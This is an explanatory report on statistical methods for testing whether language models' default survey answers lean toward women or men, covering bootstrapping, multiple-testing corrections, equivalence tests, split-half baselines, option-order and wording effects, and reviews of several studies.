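Bootstrapping is a more flexible way to estimate uncertainty. A computer draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval. If the questions come in groups, the computer draws whole groups instead of single questions. The interval shows how much the result might change with other questions of the same kind.

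Redrawing only the questions does not show how much the result might change with other people. To measure that, the computer has to redraw the men and women in the survey and recalculate the human shares each time. With 500 men and 500 women, the score of −0.15 on the lighting question has an interval of about −0.33 to +0.03, so even the direction of the lean is uncertain. With 5,000 of each, the interval is −0.21 to −0.10. A full analysis redraws both questions and people.

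When each person gives many ratings, a bootstrap also has to resample people rather than individual ratings. Neumann and colleagues used 1,592 ratings from 27 people, but their bootstrap resampled the ratings as if each came from a different person. This probably makes their results look more certain than they are.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. Neumann and colleagues tested ten topics with two prompts each, and four of their 20 *p*-values were below 0.05. Two of the four, 0.03 and 0.04, are no longer significant after the correction, while the two for claims about abortion,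 both below 0.001, remain significant.

### A thousand samples are not a thousand respondents

A researcher can easily ask a model the same question 1,000 times and use a standard formula to calculate a very narrow confidence interval. But the interval is an estimate of the model's answers, not the public's. Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question, and the model says yes 60% of the time. After 1,000 samples, the interval runs from about 57% to 63%. More samples would narrow the interval around 60% without bringing it closer to 40%.

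*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested models on security surveys and found that separate runs with the same model and prompt produced nearly identical distributions of answers. The gap between those distributions and the human one was therefore systematic, and more runs would not have closed it.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measured how many people a model's simulated answers can stand in for. They took questions with known human answers and built confidence intervals from growing numbers of simulated ones. They found the largest number at which the intervals still contained the human average often enough, and converted it into an equivalent number of people. On 385 US opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents, the most of the eight models tested. On middle-school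 mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, the models were worth about 20 or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split question, so GPT-4o's answers to such an opinion question carry about that much uncertainty, however many it generates.

Repeated sampling is still useful for measuring how often a model gives each answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends it, along with reading the model's probabilities directly where possible. The paper advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier, because that changes the distribution the researcher wants to measure.

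A model's samples for each question give its shares of the answers, and those shares should count as one result. Forty questions with 1,000 samples each therefore yield 40 scores, not 40,000. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for comparing models, standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated sampling of the same question. If the model gave the same answer to each question all 1,000 times, the standard error would be about 32 times as large, because the extra 999 answers would add no information.

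### When a test finds no lean

A non-significant result does not show that a model is neutral, because the study may have been too small to find a lean. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of shrunken versions of models, puts this distinction as "Detection is not certification". Lakens searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect", almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

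An equivalence test can provide evidence that a lean is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest lean that would be too small to matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then tries to reject two possibilities: that the true lean is at least Δ toward one side, and that it is at least Δ toward the other. With an average score *m* over *N* questions and a standard deviation *s* between questions, the two statistics are

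*t*₁ = (*m* + Δ) / (*s*/√*N*) and *t*₂ = (*m* − Δ) / (*s*/√*N*).

With a large sample, the researcher can call the lean negligible if *t*₁ is above about 1.65 and *t*₂ is below about −1.65. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval for the lean lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose a model's average standardised difference is −0.05, the standard deviation between questions is 0.5, and the margin is 0.10.

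| Number of questions | *p*-value for any lean | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.53 | −0.18 to +0.08 | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.046 | −0.09 to −0.01 | A real lean, but a negligible one |

With 40 questions, the ordinary test detects no lean, but the interval still includes leans larger than the margin. With 400, the ordinary test detects a lean, and the equivalence test shows that it is smaller than the margin. A study can also detect a lean without showing that it is negligible, or detect no lean and rule out any large enough to matter.

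A study with this margin and spread needs about 215 questions to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true lean is zero, according to Lakens's formula. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because no statistical rule determines it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, advise them to base it on the consequences of acting on the result, and to state and justify it prominently. For the lighting question, the human answers can help with the choice. Women's average is 0.17 standard deviations below the joint average, so a model that answered exactly like the average woman could count as neutral with a margin of 0.20, but not with a margin of 0.10.

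*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models in pairs, with 62 questions as the units. It sets the margin at 5 percentage points because the gap between those models and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the result depends on the margin.

### How far apart are two halves of the same public?

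Two random samples from the same population give slightly different answers. If the town asked two random groups of 50 residents about street lighting, the Wasserstein distance between them would average about 0.2. With groups of 500, it would average about 0.06. A distance can't be negative, so these chance differences never cancel out. A distance above zero between a model and people therefore proves very little unless it is larger than the distance between two random groups of people.

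Researchers can measure chance variation by repeatedly splitting the human sample into two random halves and calculating the distance between them. *GEMCo* (2026) used 1,000 splits to judge how closely a stand-in for confidential counselling conversations matched the real ones. It reports where the stand-in's distance falls among the distances between halves, and treats anything below the 95th percentile as within chance variation. The random samples must be the same sizes as the sets being compared, because smaller samples differ more by chance. *GEMCo*'s halves had 62 conversations each, but the actual comparison was between sets of 86 and 124, so a second check drew samples of those sizes.

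*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared a Qwen model with participants in a housing experiment and found that chance explained little of the gap between them. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.721 between the model and people, and 0.147 between two matched human samples. The Jensen-Shannon divergences were 0.249 and 0.009, respectively. In all 18 subgroups, the model was further from people than the human samples were from each other.

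Some comparisons are too noisy to separate models from people. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), two real samples of 100 people scored only 0.53 against each other on how answers varied with demographic traits, so a model could outscore real people. Comparing the distributions of answers did separate them, because a second human sample scored 0.99 for matching the first and no language model scored above 0.90.

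Split samples also show how well any prediction could do. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) correlated question-level results from one half of a human sample with those from the other. If that correlation is *r*, the estimated reliability of the full sample is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and its square root is roughly the correlation a perfect prediction would reach. For differences between ideological groups, *r* was only 0.35, which gives a ceiling of about 0.72. One fine-tuned model had a correlation of 0.47 with half the sample, higher than the other half's 0.35, which is possible because a model's prediction contains no sampling error of its own.

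For a signed score, researchers treat one half of the sample as the respondent and calculate the men's and women's shares from the other half. Repeating this over many splits shows how large a lean can appear by chance when there is no real one. These scores reflect only chance in who was sampled, so the bootstrap over questions is still necessary.

### The whole test, step by step

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the human population, the two groups, the questions, the score and the equivalence margin. Include questions on which the most common answer is more common in each group. Write down how many tests you will run.
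2. Calculate the share of each group that gives each answer, using the survey's weights. Combine the groups in stated proportions, and merge options that almost nobody chooses.
3. Ask the model each question many times, varying the order of the options, because order alone can shift the answers. Turn the samples into one set of shares per question.
4. Give each question a signed score, such as the standardised difference or the log-likelihood ratio. Report a distance as well, to show mismatches in spread.
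5. Score a respondent who always gives the most common human answer, and subtract that score from the model's on each question. Report the results before and after subtraction.
6. Average the scores over all questions. Bootstrap over questions, keeping related ones together, and over people, to get a confidence interval.
7. Run the sign test and the Wilcoxon test to see whether the lean comes from many questions or from a few large scores. Apply the Holm correction to all the tests that you planned.
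8. Compare the 90% confidence interval with the margin. Report whether the model has a lean that may matter, a detectable but negligible lean, no detectable lean and none large enough to matter, or an undecided result.
9. Split the human sample in two at least 1,000 times and calculate the same scores and distances between the halves, adjusting for sample size. Report where the model's results fall among them.

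## Does the way of asking create the lean?

The way of asking sometimes creates the whole lean. A model may answer the same question differently when a researcher reorders the options, changes a phrase or asks for a sentence instead of a letter. A lean that appears in only one version of the question depends on how the question was asked at least as much as on the model.

People's answers depend on the questionnaire too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which half of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, but 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades and know roughly what to expect from people. Models often react to different things than people do, and by different amounts.

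### The pull of the letter A

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the town library should open on Sundays, with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the model answers yes 90% of the time. The researcher then swaps the options, and the model answers yes 10% of the time. The model is choosing the letter A, regardless of which answer it labels. If the researcher had tested only one order, they would have reported a strong lean.

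*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found this pull in all 43 models it tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The questions were 25 multiple-choice items from the 2019 American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire on matters such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. The study read each model's probabilities for the answer letters and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people. It then rotated the answers through the letters and calculated

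A-bias = (share of choices that go to "A") − 1/(number of options).

A model whose answers didn't depend on the letters would score zero. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Some of these small models chose the same letter nearly every time. Training on instructions and human preferences left the bias about as strong as before.

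The bias affected the models' answers more than the content of the questions did. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread on both questions. Reversing the order of the two options for sex could change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female, or the other way round.

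Averaging over all orders of the options removed the pull, but the resulting answers were close to random. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gave every option nearly the same probability on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

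In the library example, the model's answers average 50% yes across both orders, just as those of a model with a balanced view would. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at each order separately. The balanced model stays near 50% yes in both, while the model that follows the letter goes from 90% to 10%.

### Why even answers resemble an evenly divided group

A model that answers nearly at random seems to side with whichever group is more evenly divided, like the random picker in the street-lighting example. Suppose a model says yes half the time, whatever the question. In one group of residents, 55% say yes to Sunday opening, and in another, 85% do. The model is 5 points from the first group and 35 from the second, so it seems to share the first group's outlook. It would still seem to if everyone in both groups gave the opposite answer, because the gaps would be the same.

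Now suppose everyone switches their answer, so that 45% of the first group and 15% of the second say yes. The model is still 5 points from the first group and 35 from the second. Because the score stays the same when both groups reverse their views, it can't be evidence about those views and measures only how evenly each group is divided.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found the same relation in two sets of opinion surveys, one with about 1,500 questions and 60 US groups and the other with about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. This suggests another explanation for why Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. In those polls, these groups had the most evenly spread answers within the categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the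 models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

The explanation works best for models whose answers are close to even. Three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not fit the pattern before the adjustment for option order. When a model nearly always repeats one answer, its answers are far from even, so the most-common-answer baseline is a more useful check.

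### Small changes of wording

A model that reacted to wording exactly as people do might still be a fair stand-in for them. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions. Each pair contained an original question from a US opinion survey and an altered version, and each model answered every question 50 times. Five of the alterations are known to shift people's answers:

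- **Leading question:** people agree more when the question begins "Wouldn't you agree...?"
- **Allow or forbid:** more people decline to allow something than are willing to forbid it.
- **Option order:** in written surveys, people favour options near the top.
- **"Don't know":** adding this option draws people away from the middle one.
- **No middle option:** removing the middle moves people to the mild options on either side.

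The table gives the average shift in percentage points for three of the models. A plus sign means the model shifted in the same direction as people, and "n.s." means the shift was not statistically significant.

| Alteration | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | +7.3 | +11.1 | +5.5 |
| Allow or forbid | −42.2 | +4.0 (n.s.) | +25.3 |
| Option order | +5.1 | −0.5 (n.s.) | −2.7 (n.s.) |
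| "Don't know" | +2.4 | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| No middle option | +12.2 | +26.5 | +25.0 |

None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five. The models also reacted to typing errors, which hardly affect people. When Tjuatja and colleagues scrambled the middle letters of words in the questions from their leading-question test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers moved by 28.7 points, about five times as much as the leading wording had moved them. Where typing errors affected both a base Llama 2 model and its chat version, which was further trained on human preferences, the effect on the chat version was 81% larger on average. Tjuatja and colleagues took the direction of the human shifts from earlier research and did not ask people all the altered questions, so their results are better for comparing the direction of human and model shifts than the size.

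Later work has found no common direction of lean that a researcher could subtract. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), answers sometimes changed depending on whether "God" had a capital letter or how "organisation" was spelled. The models were also more likely to choose "somewhat important" than "moderately important", which means nearly the same.

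### The same facts in a different order

When a model answers as a described person, researchers can also vary the description. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions as each of 200 participants in a 2021 US survey. They did this 100 times, shuffling the order of each person's demographic and ideological details but keeping the details and their wording the same.

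Changing the order of the details moved overall support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, between 44.4% and 58.4%, enough to change whether a majority was in favour. Across the 30 questions, the gap between the highest and lowest runs ranged from 5.9 to 19.9 points, and it was at least ten points on 13 of them.

These gaps compare the two most extreme runs out of 100. The standard deviation between runs was 1.3 to 4.0 points, so most runs fell much closer to the average. Some of the variation may also be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which repeated runs in one fixed order would show. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old model by 2026, so the gaps may differ in size in current models.

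Prompts usually differ in several ways at once. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) separated wording from layout by combining casual and formal wording with personal details presented as either a narrative or a structured record. A change that makes simulated individuals agree more often with the real ones can worsen the fit to the overall distribution, so the prompt that gets the most individuals right can still produce totals that lean to one side.

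In a long questionnaire, the model's earlier answers also become part of the prompt, so the order of the questions can affect its later answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traces these order effects to the internal workings of models, and finds that the effects differ between models, releases and system prompts (the standing instructions that a provider or researcher places before a conversation).

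### A letter, a rating or a sentence

Merzlyakova and colleagues changed the answer format but kept the content of the questions the same. They tested three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 360 questions from a bias test called BBQ and 158 survey questions about gender. The models chose from options in different orders, rated their agreement with a statement on scales of two to ten points, or wrote an answer freely. Each model answered every version ten times.

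In half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a man and a woman both work in the biology building, and the question is which of them is the scientist. The right response is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

score = (share of answers that name someone) × (2 × share of those that fit the stereotype − 1),

expressed as a percentage. It is +100 if the model always names the stereotypical person and 0 if it always says that nobody can tell.

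| Model | Options | Agreement ratings | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 |

Mistral was the most biased of the three models with options and the least biased in free text. But its free-text score is low because it named somebody in only 2.5% of its answers, compared with 36.5% with options. Calculating back from the scores, about 72% of the answers that named somebody fit the stereotype with options, and about 78% did in free text. Mistral named somebody less often in free text, but there is no sign that its choices were fairer when it did. The free-text scores may also be somewhat too low, because another model sorted those answers and occasionally counted one that named somebody as undecided.

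The near-zero scores for ratings are misleading in a different way. About a third of Mistral's ratings (34.7%) were strongly in favor of the stereotype, but ratings against it nearly cancelled them out.

Changing only the order of the options also changed Mistral's score. On questions about "the man" and "the woman", it was +7.4 when "unknown" came first, the man second and the woman third, but +30.7 when the man came first and "unknown" second.

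On the survey questions, Merzlyakova and colleagues measured distance from the US public with a combined score on which 0 is a perfect match. Mistral was the closest of the three models with options (0.31, against 0.37 for Gemma) and the furthest with ratings (0.23, against 0.16 for Gemma). Every model's distance was lower with ratings, partly because of how the researchers converted the ratings into shares. This weakens comparisons between formats, but it doesn't change the fact that Mistral went from closest to furthest. Larger models may react differently.

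The kind of question can matter as much as the form of the answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested eight leading models on two sets of Swiss political questions. One was a voter questionnaire about policy proposals. The other was 48 real referendums, for which the models read the official summary and voted yes or no. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

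Barmettler favors the explanation that left-wing parties recommend change more often, while some models tend to reject concrete changes of any kind. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Switching from a four-point scale to yes or no lowered agreement in general, but he argues that this alone could not reverse the order of the parties. The models appeared to lean left on the questionnaire but looked centrist on the referendums, so a study that used only one of them would have reported a different lean depending on which it chose.

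### Refusals and forced choices

Many tests require the model to answer with only a letter. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites earlier research in which models took substantively different positions when they had to use a four-point political scale than when they could write freely. Offering a middle option does not solve this, because people choose it both when they hold a moderate view and when they have no view.

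Some models often decline to answer when the prompt doesn't insist on an answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that under this condition, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. The position of the "unknown" option had a small effect in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), where the model chose it 92.6% of the time when it was listed first and about 95% of the time in the other two positions.

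How often a model refuses to answer can vary widely with how it is asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions when given the short German summary, but 13% when given the full text. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when given longer texts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 8.8% of conversations in which a user asked directly for its opinion. When the user argued a case instead, every model in the study refused at most 1% of the time.

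Refusals create a lean when a model declines more often on one side of an issue, or to one kind of user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far answers moved toward the views of the person asking, expressed as a slope. For a Gemma model on climate change, the slope was 0.20 with refusals left out and 0.69 with each refusal scored as the midpoint of the scale. The model had mainly refused sceptics, so the added midpoints made its answers to them look more sceptical. For vaccines, the slope rose from 0.61 to 0.87. Leaving refusals out describes only the answers the model gave, while scoring them as midpoints assumes that users take a refusal as a centrist view, so a report should give both figures.

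### Language, temperature and version

Barmettler asked the models about the same referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50%. Mistral Large answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh.

Mistral refused 20 of the 48 questions in Romansh and said yes to 23 of the other 28. Its share of yes votes would be 48% if every refusal meant no and 90% if every refusal meant yes. Even 48% is far above the German figure, so refusals cannot explain the whole difference between the two languages.

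Amayuelas and colleagues found that the shifts between languages followed a similar pattern in all 11 models they tested. The pattern changed with the topic, so a single correction for a language such as Spanish would not work across topics. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the shared pattern may come from the translations.

Their study also gives the clearest figure for the effect of temperature. Differences between individual prompts accounted for 88% of the variation, and that share did not change at a temperature of 0. The prompts differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they asked about, as well as in phrasing. A low temperature makes a model repeat its answer to a particular prompt, but a different prompt can still produce a different answer.

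A new model version can lean differently from the one before it, but so far these shifts show no consistent direction. Among 12 pairs of earlier and later models in Barmettler's questionnaire data, six shifted one way and six the other. A steady drift remains possible, because even if models tended to shift the same way three times in four, 12 pairs would give only about a 39% chance of detecting it.

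### Are newer models steadier?

The order of the options has little effect on many models' answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, moving an option to first place raised its share of answers by only 2.1 points on average. For 82.7% of the combinations of question and model, all 33 draws gave the same answer, including 12 with the options reversed. But an average over models can hide large exceptions. GPT-5 mini's answers shifted by up to 23.3 points toward the last option on yes-or-no questions, and by 15.8 points toward the first when it restated its view openly.

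Newer models still change their answers depending on how a question sounds. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) added short tags to otherwise identical sentences and found a 25-point difference in agreement between two of the tags, averaged over 45 models. The newer models resisted users who sounded confident, but nearly all models went along with users who sounded tentative. Part of that contrast may arise because a tentative phrase also weakens the claim.

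Steadiness also varies between models of the same generation, as it does between GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large across languages, so even recent models need the checks. A steady answer may still be unrepresentative, since a model can lean the same way in every order.

### Controls, and leans that survive them

The following controls cover the effects above.

| Control | What to do |
|---|---|
| Shuffled options | Put every answer in every position equally often, and report each order as well as the average. |
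| Paraphrases | Ask each question in several wordings, including opposed pairs such as "allow" and "forbid". |
| Reversed scales | Swap the ends of the scale in half of the samples, then convert the answers back. |
| Several formats | Use options, ratings and free text, and include concrete decisions as well as general statements. |
| Shuffled context | Vary the order of the questions and of the facts in any persona prompt. |
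| Recorded refusals | Count refusals by question, format and language. Report results without them, and with all of them assigned to each side in turn. |
| Full records | State the exact model version, date, language, temperature and system prompt. |

Reversing scales can make a large difference with small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring the Machine* used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each survey question. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can reverse options, shuffle questions and remove middle or "don't know" options.

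After running the controls, a researcher should calculate the signed lean for each arrangement before averaging. The following standardised scores are for two hypothetical models, and a minus sign means a lean toward more public spending.

| Arrangement | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Options, original order | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Options, reversed order | −0.28 | +0.10 |
| Agreement ratings | −0.15 | −0.05 |
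| Free text | −0.22 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Both averages are negative, and with enough questions both could be statistically significant. Model P's average stays between −0.22 and −0.27 whichever arrangement is left out, although the size of its lean depends on the format. Model Q's average becomes +0.03 without the original order, so its lean came from that one arrangement.

With more arrangements, the bootstrap can resample wordings and orders as well as questions and people, so the confidence interval includes the uncertainty from the way of asking. A lean passes this test if the interval stays on one side of zero and the lean doesn't depend on any single arrangement.

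Published results differ on whether a lean persists when the way of asking changes. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, a model's answers bunched around round numbers when it had to choose from 0, 10, 20 and so on, and were smoother when it could give any number up to 100, but its average was too low in both cases. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answer options moved the main score only from 0.570 to 0.584. By contrast, the left-wing lean in Barmettler's questionnaire did not carry over to the referendums.

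A lean that fails the controls can still affect people who use the model in the format that produces it. If a company uses Model Q to simulate survey respondents and gives them a multiple-choice questionnaire in one fixed order, its results will include the model's lean of −0.50. Someone who asks Model Q the same questions in a chat will see almost no lean.

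## Do default answers side with women or with men?

On questions about values, models' default answers have been slightly more common among women than among men, but on questions about harm and reasonable conduct, they have been closer to men's answers. Most of these leans are small, and some may be side effects of a lean that has little to do with gender.

### A slight lean toward women on values

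In 2025, Zhang and colleagues collected four models' default answers to 68 questions from the two sections of the World Values Survey in which men and women differed most. The questions covered topics such as what children should learn at home, whether men make better political leaders than women, and whether abortion, divorce or cheating on taxes can ever be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of 45,995 men and 51,130 women, collected between 2017 and 2022.

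All four models had negative average log-likelihood ratios, which means a lean toward women's answers.

| Model | Average log-likelihood ratio | How much more common its answers were among women | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.047 | 4.8% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.038 | 3.9% | 0.175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.026 | 2.6% | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.014 | 1.4% | 0.302 |

The percentages in the third column are relative, so an answer that 30% of men and 31.4% of women give would have GPT-4o-mini's average score. Only GPT-4o-mini's lean was statistically significant, and it remained significant after a Holm correction for testing four models. The model sided with women on 19 more of the 68 questions than with men.

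To judge whether −0.047 is a small score, we need to know what a woman would score. Another survey, the 2020 American National Election Studies, gives a rough idea. It asked Americans how they would feel if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights.

| | Upset | Neither | Pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.4% | 27.7% | 20.9% |
| Men | 42.8% | 34.3% | 22.9% |
| Log-likelihood ratio | −0.18 | +0.21 | +0.09 |

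On this question, a model that copied women's answers exactly would average only −0.016. But a model that always answered "upset", the most common answer among both women and men, would score −0.18.

GPT-4o-mini's lean is therefore small in absolute terms, but it may well be larger than that of a model that answered exactly as women do. A model could get such a score by tending to give popular answers. Zhang and colleagues did not check for this by including a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

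The output limit reported for this task is probably a mistake. The description of the method gives a limit of three tokens (word-pieces), but one of the prompts asks for 19 ratings in a numbered list, which would never fit. The published *p*-values match a Wilcoxon test with a score on all 68 questions for every model, so the models must have given complete answers.

Other weaknesses could affect the size of the lean or its significance. Zhang and colleagues describe scoring one answer per question and do not mention changing the order of the options. The Wilcoxon test also treats all 68 questions as independent, but many are related. For example, 11 of them come from a single list of qualities to encourage in children. Respondents may choose at most five, so choosing one leaves less room for the others.

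The human reference also pools people from many countries. If women make up more of the sample in some countries than in others, a difference between countries can look like a difference between women and men. Calculating the scores separately for each country would prevent this.

All four models are old by the standards of December 2026, and Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini were small models even when they were new.

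### Closer to men on harm and reasonable conduct

In January 2024, Neumann and colleagues published a result in the opposite direction. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and American crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely each of 160 claims was to harm some groups more than others. Based on earlier surveys, the researchers expected men and women to disagree about claims on abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues, and to mostly agree about topics such as sport and the weather.

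On abortion, the model's default ratings were much closer to men's than to women's. The average squared error was 0.86 for men and 2.16 for women, or 0.57 and 1.69 with a second wording of the prompt. On most other topics, the model's ratings were about equally far from both. The errors on LGBTQ issues were 1.02 for men and 1.27 for women. On claims about Black Americans they were 0.74 and 0.53, so the ratings were slightly closer to women's. Neither of these differences was significant, and only the difference on abortion remained significant after the Holm correction.

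This comparison relies on little human data, especially from women. Men supplied 69% of the ratings according to the study's text, or 67% based on its counts. If the average woman rated about as many claims as the average man, only about nine of the 27 raters were women. On abortion, women gave 61 ratings of 19 claims, or about three per claim, so one or two women with unusual views could have shifted many of those averages.

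The extra noise in women's averages would add only about 0.15 to the difference between the errors, but the difference on abortion was 1.30 with one prompt and 1.12 with the other. Men also gave two-thirds of the human ratings, so the zero point of the z-scores was closer to men's average, which brought the model closer to men. This effect is also too small to explain the result on abortion unless men and women differed enormously in their ratings overall. The result probably describes these raters correctly, but it is weak evidence about American women in general.

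A much newer study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), also found that models' answers were closer to men's. It compared 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI with 500 people. The 25 questions were about quantities a court might have to judge, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take, how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone, or how many inappropriate comments a co-worker can make before somebody should report them. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount. Each model answered each question 20 times with an estimate of the reasonable amount.

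The models' answers mostly fell within the human range. On average, they were closer to men's answers than to women's, and also closer to those of white, older and more educated people. The pattern is subtle and appears only when the questions are taken together. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive and ask for more systematic research.

That caution is warranted because only about half of the participants gave reasonable amounts, so the comparison between men and women includes only roughly 250 people. The models' answers also varied much less than people's did, so if men's answers were less spread out than women's, that alone could bring the models closer to men.

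### Women's answers, or progressive answers?

The findings of Zhang, Neumann and Patel and their colleagues are compatible because the three studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked models for personal values and compared the answers with a worldwide survey. Neumann and colleagues asked an older model to judge harm and compared its judgments with those of 27 Americans. Patel and colleagues asked for quantities, which have no obvious connection to the values in the first study. A model could consider abortion justifiable, as women do slightly more often than men, and still give a low harm rating to a false claim about abortion.

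Zhang and colleagues suggest that their result arises because both the models and women tended to give progressive answers. All four models were more accepting of abortion than the world average, and the gap was especially large between the models and men. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini also consistently rejected statements about traditional gender roles. If women are somewhat more progressive than men, a model that favours progressive answers for any reason will seem to side with women.

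Suppose a town asks its residents whether it should open a night shelter for homeless people.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are progressive | 60% | 40% |
| Progressives who say yes | 80% | 80% |
| Conservatives who say yes | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone who says yes | 60% | 50% |

A model that says yes gets a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.50/0.60) = −0.18, which is on the women's side. But among progressives, women and men say yes equally often, and the same is true among conservatives, so the score is zero when the comparison is between people with the same politics. Yes is the progressive answer, and it is more common among women only because more women are progressive.

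Researchers could separate the two explanations in three ways.

- **Compare like with like.** Calculate the shares of men and women who give each answer separately for people on the left, in the centre and on the right. A lean toward women that remains within each political group isn't a by-product of politics.
- **Use questions on which the two explanations disagree.** In many countries, women are more religious than men. A model that sides with women should therefore rate religion as more important than men do, while a model that sides with progressives should rate it as less important.
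- **Look across questions.** Give each question one score for women against men and another for progressives against conservatives, then fit a line through the pairs of scores. The gender score at the point where the political score is zero estimates the lean toward women that politics does not explain.

The World Values Survey asks people to place themselves on a left-right scale, so Zhang and colleagues' approach could include all three checks without a new survey. The same checks would work for age and education, which might explain why the models in Patel and colleagues' study came closer to men. If a lean toward women disappeared in these checks, the explanation for it would change, but the unadjusted score would still correctly describe whose answers the model's resemble.

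The progressive explanation does not fit every result. In the surveys that Neumann and colleagues cite, American women held more egalitarian views than men on abortion, immigration, race and LGBTQ rights. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of claims about abortion were closer to men's, when a general progressive lean might have brought them closer to women's. Differences in the task, the model or the people could each explain this. To find out which, researchers would have to give both tasks to the same models and the same people.

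### Answering as a man or as a woman

Persona prompts can distort the difference between men and women even on topics where a model's default answers don't lean much toward either. Neumann and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as a man or a woman, and compared the gap between its two sets of ratings with the gap between real men's and women's ratings.

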